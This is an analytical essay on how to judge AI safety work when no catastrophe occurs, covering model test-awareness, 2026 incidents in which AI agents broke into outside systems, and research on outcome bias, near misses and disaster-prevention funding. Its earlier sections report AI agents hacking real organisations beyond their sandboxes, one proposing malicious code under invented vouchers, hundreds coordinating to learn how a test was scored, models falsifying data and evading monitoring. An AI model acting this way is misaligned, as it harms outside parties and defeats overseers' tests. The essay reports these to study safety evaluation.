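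Models' awareness of being tested has become a bigger problem since 2025. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI excluded the tasks with those signs and recalculated, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The check is sensible, but it misses awareness that the model doesn't write down.

Apollo had three days to test Astra before its release. In one exercise Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. At the highest effort setting, however, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI's next model seems even harder to judge. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2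 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, showed more signs of knowing it was in a test, and was better at evading some kinds of monitoring.

Both sides can use this problem to dismiss results they don't like. A skeptic can say that Astra attacked outsiders in 29.2% of AISI's runs because it knew they were imaginary, and someone more worried can say that it left OpenAI's traps alone because it knew they were traps. Each explanation could be correct.

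Testers can measure protections against deliberate misuse more directly, by timing experts as they try to get past them. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release from December 2025, describes AISI's attempts to find a general way round models' safety rules. This took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, about 40 times as long. AISI eventually got past the protections on every system it tested, so such safeguards slow attackers and deter casual users, but a patient attacker can still succeed.

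### Capable models with little safety training

Krishnan's comparison between developers is one of the skeptics' best arguments. If safety work had been preventing a catastrophe, the systems built without it by the Chinese companies he names in Freethink, such as ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, should have caused one.

A common reply is that the companies copied their safety methods from more careful rivals, as Italy may have benefited from other countries' year 2000 repairs. Some evidence supports this. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025, it described a stage of training for harmlessness, and reinforcement learning from human feedback has been public for years. Some developers also train their models on the answers of a rival's model, which could pass on that model's habits along with its abilities. OpenAI has strengthened its protections against this, which suggests that others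 have tried it.

But copying can't explain much of the lack of a catastrophe so far, because several of these companies let anyone download their models. A person who has the model can train it further and remove much of what the developer taught it. In October 2026 AISI reported that deleting dangerous material from the training data worked well as a safeguard for biological models but wouldn't necessarily survive further training. People with bad intentions have therefore had access to capable models with few working safeguards for some time. That they haven't caused a catastrophe is evidence that the risk was low at that level of ability even without safeguards, and skeptics deserve credit for pointing to it.

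The models' capability matters, though, because these open models trail the best ones. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven, people will first be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra sometime between about January and April 2027. That will be a harder test of Krishnan's comparison, and it would be useful for both sides to record their predictions now.

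A quiet result wouldn't be easy to interpret. Defenders have the better models for several months before attackers catch up, and they can use that time to find and fix weaknesses. If they succeed, skeptics will say that ordinary security was enough, while people who warned about AI will say that companies gave defenders that time by releasing their most dangerous models cautiously.

It may also be that no model has yet reached the dangerous level. Leike was making a version of this argument when he spoke of alignment "on easy mode". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says in Transformer that he thinks trouble is especially likely when AI goes from being less powerful than people to more powerful, because a system can then do many more things, including hiding what it does. This is a good reason not to treat the record of today's developers, whether careless or careful, as a forecast. If no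 existing model could cause a catastrophe, safety work hasn't prevented one yet, and a company can't cite its clean record as proof that its methods work.

Careful developers have had incidents too. The AI agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with large safety teams. These companies had some of the most capable models, and they were giving them hacking exercises, looking for problems and publishing some of what they found. A company that does none of this could have had similar incidents without anyone noticing, so counting known incidents by developer would be a very unfair comparison.

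### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

In late July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during the company's tests. According to Help Net Security, a mistake had left a contractor's testing environment connected to the internet. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website for Medicare statistics and opened files that weren't public.

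AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, the agent proposed malicious code to a real software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

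On the day AISI published this, OpenAI disclosed another case that an outside testing company had found, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The series of disclosures that summer probably reflects both more capable agents and more people checking old records.

The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had put no limits on the agents' network access. Since their classifiers were also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. His criticism is fair, and AISI largely accepts it. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who wondered whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures were a stunt to advertise powerful products. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI learned of its agents' attack from the victim, and AISI, a government institute, had no product to sell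 when it published its own mistake.

The harm in AISI's case was limited mainly by ordinary security practices. The maintainer who refused the code was following a practice that predates concerns about rogue AI. A member of the public who suspected the code followed standard practice by opening it in an isolated environment. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Once staff had looked into the alert, they shut everything down within an hour.

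Safety work also helped to cause these incidents. The agents were doing hacking exercises, which AISI and the companies run largely because people have warned about what AI might do, and AISI had removed protections that the public versions have. Without such tests, though, the same failures might have happened in ordinary use. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. It has since used what it learned to create new tests, including 100 simulated scenarios in its *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines why the model acted as it did.

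The incidents also led AISI and OpenAI to pause some work. AISI stopped all related tests and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. Later that month it said it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

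Safety work may deserve some credit for these pauses, but OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and almost any business would stop to make repairs after that. The best evidence that safety work made a difference is that OpenAI's rules for severe dangers required safeguards even when only its own staff were using Astra, which customers had no way to demand. OpenAI would probably have fixed the leak anyway, but the rules probably made its response broader.

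Each of the four explanations can account for these events, though none does so perfectly.

| Explanation | How it accounts for the incidents | What it explains less well |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was small | The agents wanted to finish exercises, and did limited damage even with protections removed | Models deceived real people without instructions to do so, and their abilities are growing quickly |
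| Ordinary engineering sufficed | Code review and general monitoring caught the worst attempt, and the testers then fixed their mistakes | At Hugging Face, the agents got in and their developer didn't notice |
| Safety work prevented it | Tests exposed the behaviour, and developers added controls before releasing stronger models | The tests created much of the danger, and older security practices did most of the catching |
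| We were lucky | One alert maintainer stood between the malicious code and its users | Nothing suggests that a catastrophe was within reach, even if he had missed it |

These cases nearly caused serious harm, and some did cause harm, but none came close to causing a catastrophe. AISI's case gives the most support to ordinary engineering, and the attack on Hugging Face gives much less.

Luck would matter more if such attempts became common. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. If reviewers catch nine out of ten malicious contributions, they have only a 35% chance of stopping all of ten attempts, and about a 0.5% chance of stopping all of fifty. A safeguard that worked in July 2026 could therefore fail a few years later because there were more attempts, even if everyone was just as careful.

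At least one attack that year caused serious disruption. In late November hackers using AI hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and on the fifth day millions of people still couldn't use many of its online benefits services. The government had not said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. The attack's implications depend on which model the hackers used and how much it helped them. If they used one that anyone can download, Krishnan's comparison between developers would look weaker. If they got past the safeguards on a commercial model, the residual risk of misuse is higher than its developer thought. If AI gave them only minor help, the attack is weak evidence about both the comparison and the risk.

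## What happens to trust and funding when nothing goes wrong

After an uneventful transition, people will have to decide whether to keep paying for safety work and whether to keep listening to those who called for it. Psychologists and political scientists have studied similar decisions, mostly about surgery, storms and floods. Their results are mixed, but on the whole they suggest less loss of trust than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

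### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Outcome bias is judging a decision partly by its result, even when you know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. Success would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students' average rating of the decision was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

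Across the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said outcomes shouldn't count, but their ratings still showed the bias. The sample was tiny, at twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a replication with 692 people online, which compared different people's ratings instead of asking each person to rate both versions.

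Another of the 1988 experiments is closer to the argument about AI. A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their rating of the safe choice also depended on how the gamble would have turned out. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if he learned that he would have lost the gamble, and at 9.3 if he learned that he would have won.

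A company that takes a big risk with AI and avoids disaster is like the man who gambled and won, so people will probably think its decision was better than it was. Someone who paid for safety work is more like the man who took the $200. People would think better of paying for that work if they knew that skipping it would have led to disaster, but after an uneventful transition nobody can tell them whether it would have. Outcome bias could therefore help the reckless more than the careful, even though both had the same good outcome.

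### Near misses

In *Close encounters*, Robin Dillon describes two ways to interpret a near miss. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can see a disaster they avoided, which makes the city seem resilient, or one that almost happened, which makes it seem vulnerable. She reports that people who see resilience are less likely to protect themselves from the next storm. In her view, this is mainly because the near miss changes how bad they imagine a storm would be, rather than how likely they think it is.

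*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) argues that the reassurance people take from a near miss is often a mistake, because they escaped by luck. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines how near misses can lead people to take more risk or less. Other psychologists ran an experiment with 241 residents of flood-prone and safe areas, and found that people who read about a near miss judged the risk of flooding to be lower, whether or not they had been through a flood themselves.

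NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Pieces of insulating foam often broke off the fuel tank during launch, and for years every shuttle they hit came home. Managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board.

Not every near miss should be described as an almost-disaster. If an AI agent runs into five working safeguards, it's accurate to call the system resilient. But "vulnerable" is more accurate if one volunteer happens to reject the agent's malicious code, as in AISI's failed exercise in 2026. The company involved often writes the first description, and it usually prefers to look resilient.

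### False alarms

About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. If people behaved like the villagers in the fable, hardly anyone would still take shelter.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, tested this with four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. They matched each person to the record of warnings in their county, where on average nearly nine in ten had been false. People overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the true rate. The true rate also didn't predict whether they had taken protective action after a warning. But people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice more of the false ones.

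The result was similar for hurricanes. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. According to Dillon, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the wasted trip played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave again when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

However, economists who compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Lim and colleagues also cite research in which false alarms lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and made them less willing to respond to future warnings.

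The casualty study deserves a lot of weight because it counts deaths, while the surveys rely on what people remember doing. But places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways the economists couldn't measure. False alarms most likely do some damage, though far less than in the fable.

There are two reasons to expect false alarms about AI to do more damage. One tornado warning in four is followed by a tornado, so people regularly see that forecasters are sometimes right. Nobody can build a similar record for warnings of a catastrophe that has never happened. Sheltering from a tornado also takes only a few minutes, whereas some people who warn about AI want the whole world to slow down, and the public would be less forgiving of false alarms that demanded so much more of them.

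### What voters reward

Governments can lose interest in prevention even if nobody has raised a false alarm. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in American counties from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Relief worth $19 a person, compared with none, was associated with an estimated gain of about one percentage point of the vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

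Disaster preparedness seems to have been a much better investment than relief, yet the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. By one estimate, each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in all. These figures are rough, and statistical uncertainty alone would allow anything from under $2 to about $13 for the first cycle. They are also averages, so the next project might be less useful.

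One of several reasons Healy and Malhotra suggest is that voters can't see what damage a storm would have done without the preparation. A flood victim who receives a cheque, by contrast, knows what the government did.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, 2024) think this research has made voters look worse than they are. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would put relief first. They also asked people to judge an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A follow-up survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds, found similar priorities.

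People seem to vote for prevention when it is on the ballot, though they may give more responsible answers in a survey than in a polling booth. In general elections between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 9 of the 11 disaster-preparedness measures (82%) that state legislatures put on the ballot, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures over a similar period. Some of the preparedness votes came soon after a disaster, which probably helped.

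The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Gilens and colleagues told people exactly how much the governor had spent and on what, but real voters rarely find out that a dam has been strengthened. If ignorance is the problem, an uneventful transition needn't destroy support for safety work, but supporters of that work would have to show people what it did.

### A stockpile that California gave up

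American preparedness spending, excluding money for firefighters, fell from $1.59 a person in the 2000 election cycle to $0.53 in the 2004 cycle. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a new focus on terrorism, so it isn't an example of a government growing complacent because nothing had happened.

California is a better example. In 2006, when experts feared a bird flu pandemic, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger began a programme that would cost more than $200 million. The state bought three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each, about 2,400 ventilators and some 50 million N95 masks. The bird flu pandemic never came, and the swine flu pandemic of 2009 was milder than many had feared. In 2011 Governor Jerry Brown, who faced a huge budget deficit, stopped paying to store and maintain the equipment. According to a 2020 investigation by the Los Angeles Times and Reveal, this saved at most $5.8 million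 a year.

The saving came to about $52 million over the nine years before COVID-19. In April 2020 the state agreed to spend nearly $1 billion on masks from a single supplier. We can't just subtract one figure from the other, because masks expire and 50 million of them wouldn't have lasted long. But officials were also searching for ventilators and hospital beds that spring.

The deficit forced Brown to cut something, and the quiet years probably made the stockpile an easier choice. Nobody would immediately complain about losing a hospital stored in a warehouse. Safety work may face the same problem after an uneventful transition, when it competes for money with things people are already using.

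### GPT-2, a small case with two explanations

OpenAI has already faced this argument on a small scale. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose, but at first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

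Skeptics took the uneventful release of GPT-2 as proof that the alarm had been silly. The model tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, and anyone who wanted fake news could already pay a person to write it. Some researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. Supporters of the staged release could reply that it had given people nine months to prepare. During that time, outside researchers tested how believable readers found the model's writing and whether extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI built a program that detected about 95% of GPT-2's text.

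The best evidence came from two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen. In August 2019 they published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could download it more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and no wave of misuse followed. So withholding the full model probably prevented very little harm in those months. It could have prevented some earlier in the year, but the simplest explanation is that the danger was small.

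That doesn't make the staged release a bad decision. It had few downsides for OpenAI, and the company called it an experiment at the time and said it wasn't sure it was the right decision. Many news outlets left this out of their headlines and reported that the model was "too dangerous" to release. Years later, people still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm by OpenAI, usually without mentioning the company's doubts.

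OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 did no obvious harm to its funding. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, in the middle of the model's staged release. Investors may have taken the warning as a sign that OpenAI's next models would be valuable. Independent researchers have no models to sell, so a false alarm may do them more damage.

### The worry about crying wolf

Some people who work on AI safety worry about this themselves. In December 2025, MIT Technology Review published *The AI doomers feel undeterred*, a set of interviews with prominent people in the field after a year in which many users had found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. Most of those interviewed were as worried as before, though some expected dangerous AI to take longer. Stuart Russell said his concern had never depended on the danger being close. He said that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit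 the Earth in several decades, nobody would wait until the year before to start thinking about it.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more concerned about credibility. She expected that if the most dramatic short-term forecasts failed, critics would tell everyone never to listen to the forecasters again. She thought this would be unfair to someone who had given an outcome only a 20% chance and considered that enough to take seriously. She also expected the damage to spread to people who worried about AI safety but had never made short-term forecasts.

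Toner is right about the unfairness. Suppose someone correctly warns that each of five new models has an independent 20% chance of causing a serious disaster. There is still a 33% chance that none of them does. In that case, most people would have stopped listening by the sixth warning, though it would deserve as much attention as the first. The villagers in the fable had a better reason to ignore the boy, because he had been lying.

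But people outside the field can't see that the 20% was correct. They see five warnings and no disasters, which is about three times as likely if the true risk was close to zero as if it was 20%. So it's reasonable for them to trust the forecaster somewhat less, but not to stop listening altogether.

Vague warnings create a different problem. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No company stopped, more powerful systems appeared, and there was no catastrophe. The signatories hadn't forecast one by any particular date, so its absence doesn't prove them wrong. But critics can easily remember the letter as a false alarm, and the signatories have no stated probability to cite in reply.

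It makes more sense to save the most dramatic language for the most dangerous cases than to stay quiet until the danger is obvious. Waiting would protect the reputation of the person giving the warning, but the warning might then come too late to be useful. On the other hand, someone who describes every new model as a possible end of the world will have nothing stronger to say about the one that worries them most.

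### Who pays for safety work

Public opinion may matter less than these studies suggest, because a few institutions pay for much of the work. By rough estimates, philanthropists gave somewhat over $100 million to AI safety in 2024, and about half came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Britain's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year. AI companies also employ safety researchers but generally don't publish what they spend on them.

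With so few funders, it could do more damage if one board or minister changed their mind than if the public gradually lost interest. Governments have already changed their emphasis. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. That June, the American government dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute. These changes followed two years without an AI disaster, but the newly elected administration's general dislike of regulation probably explains more of the shift.

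### A funder's decision

Suppose a foundation director is deciding whether to stop funding safety work after an uneventful transition. She accepts the probabilities from the earlier example, in which each of the four explanations began at 25%. She expects the next generation of AI to bring risks of the same kind and assumes, for simplicity, that all the safety work depends on her money. If safety work prevented a catastrophe, she thinks the risk without it would have been 50%.

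| Explanation | Probability after a quiet outcome | Risk next time if the work continues | Risk next time if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger was small | 29% | 1% | 1% |
| Ordinary engineering sufficed | 29% | 2% | 2% |
| Safety work prevented it | 28% | 5% | 50% |
| We were lucky | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 9.6% | 22.1% |

Stopping adds about 12.5 percentage points to the average risk. All of this comes from the third row, where there is a 28% chance that stopping would raise the risk by 45 points. The director can think safety work was probably unnecessary or ineffective and still have a good reason to pay for it.

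The skeptic from the earlier example, who gave this explanation only 8%, would estimate that stopping adds about 3.5 points of risk. The worried person, at 55%, would estimate about 25. Even the skeptic's figure is large, but it depends on the invented 50%. If safety work had only lowered the risk from 6% to 5%, stopping would add less than 0.3 points on the director's probabilities. She can't learn from a quiet outcome which of these figures is closer to the truth.

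Skeptics can reasonably object that this reasoning would justify spending forever. Suppose the work continues through ten independent periods, each with the risks in the table, and all ten are quiet. The probability that safety work is preventing a catastrophe is then still about 26%, so stopping would add 11.6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Luck is almost ruled out as an explanation, but the director has learned very little about whether she can stop, and more quiet years may not settle the question in her lifetime.

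The director should weigh the cost of safety work against its expected benefit. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, lowering its probability by 12.5 percentage points is worth up to $1.25 trillion, far more than anyone spends on AI safety. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the work prevented a 45-point increase, it would be worth at most $4.5 million. This calculation limits spending, and the limit falls as she becomes more skeptical. There is no limit if she treats extinction as an infinite loss, and skeptics are right to reject that version. She should also count the harms of delay, such as medical treatments that arrive later because developers were careful.

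She can also cut the least useful work first and see what happens, rather than funding everything or nothing. Suppose there are normally four serious near misses a year, and she expects eight if she cuts work that was keeping them down. Seeing four or fewer in the year after the cut is about six times as likely if the work wasn't helping as if it was. That result would lower the probability that the work was helping from 28% to about 6%, telling her far more than ten quiet periods did.

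Staged cuts also carry risks. If risk rose in proportion to the cut, cutting a quarter of safety work for one period would add about 3 points to the average risk, so the early cuts should be small, short and easy to reverse. Researchers who leave may not come back. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to succeed would cause no near misses beforehand, so work on that danger is a poor place to begin cutting.

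Smallpox shows that people can stop a successful precaution at a sensible time. The United States ended routine vaccination in 1972, more than twenty years after its last outbreak, although the virus was still spreading in a few other countries. By then the vaccine, which was killing several Americans a year, was a greater danger to them than the disease. Officials could make that comparison because doctors recognized smallpox easily and could vaccinate around any new case. The director would also need a way to notice the danger returning in time to restart the work.

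### Ways to protect trust

People who warn about AI could give a probability with each warning. A listener who hears "20%" has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens. Weather research offers some support for including probabilities. Lim and colleagues cite work by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who found that reducing false alarms didn't significantly affect how people responded to winter weather warnings, but that people made better decisions when a forecast included the probability of freezing temperatures.

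The weakness of attaching a probability to a warning is that other people drop the number when they repeat it, as many journalists dropped OpenAI's doubts about GPT-2. Forecasters also earn trust from their probabilities only if they publish many of them for others to check. Someone whose 20% warnings come true about a fifth of the time has a record worth trusting. Warnings about catastrophe alone can't provide such a record, so forecasters would need to include smaller events, such as break-ins by AI agents.

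Better evidence supports publishing what safety work prevented and how. The students in the gambling experiment had a higher opinion of the safe choice when they learned that the gamble would have lost. The voters in the surveys rewarded prevention when someone told them about it. Dillon found that people took more precautions after a near miss if they knew how close it had come to causing harm. An AI company could report, for example, that a safeguard blocked an attack, what the attack would have reached, and whether another safeguard would have stopped it.

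But a company that reports its own successes has an incentive to exaggerate them, and publishing some details would help attackers. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names before sharing what it learns. An outside body could do the same for AI and check each claim that a safeguard mattered. Its reports would be more convincing if they also listed the safeguards that had never stopped anything.

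Admitting which warnings were wrong is probably the proposal that needs the fewest resources and the one people will like least. It would help distinguish forecasters who learn from those who just postpone the predicted date. Paul Berg is a good model, since he accepted that the harms he had feared from recombinant DNA hadn't appeared. But critics can quote anyone who admits a mistake about AI, while colleagues who say nothing avoid the embarrassment. An organization could make this easier by publishing a yearly list of all its forecasts, right and wrong, so that nobody has to volunteer their mistakes. Skeptics should publish one too, since a skeptic who wrongly predicted that AI agents would never break into anything has also given people bad advice about what to prepare for.
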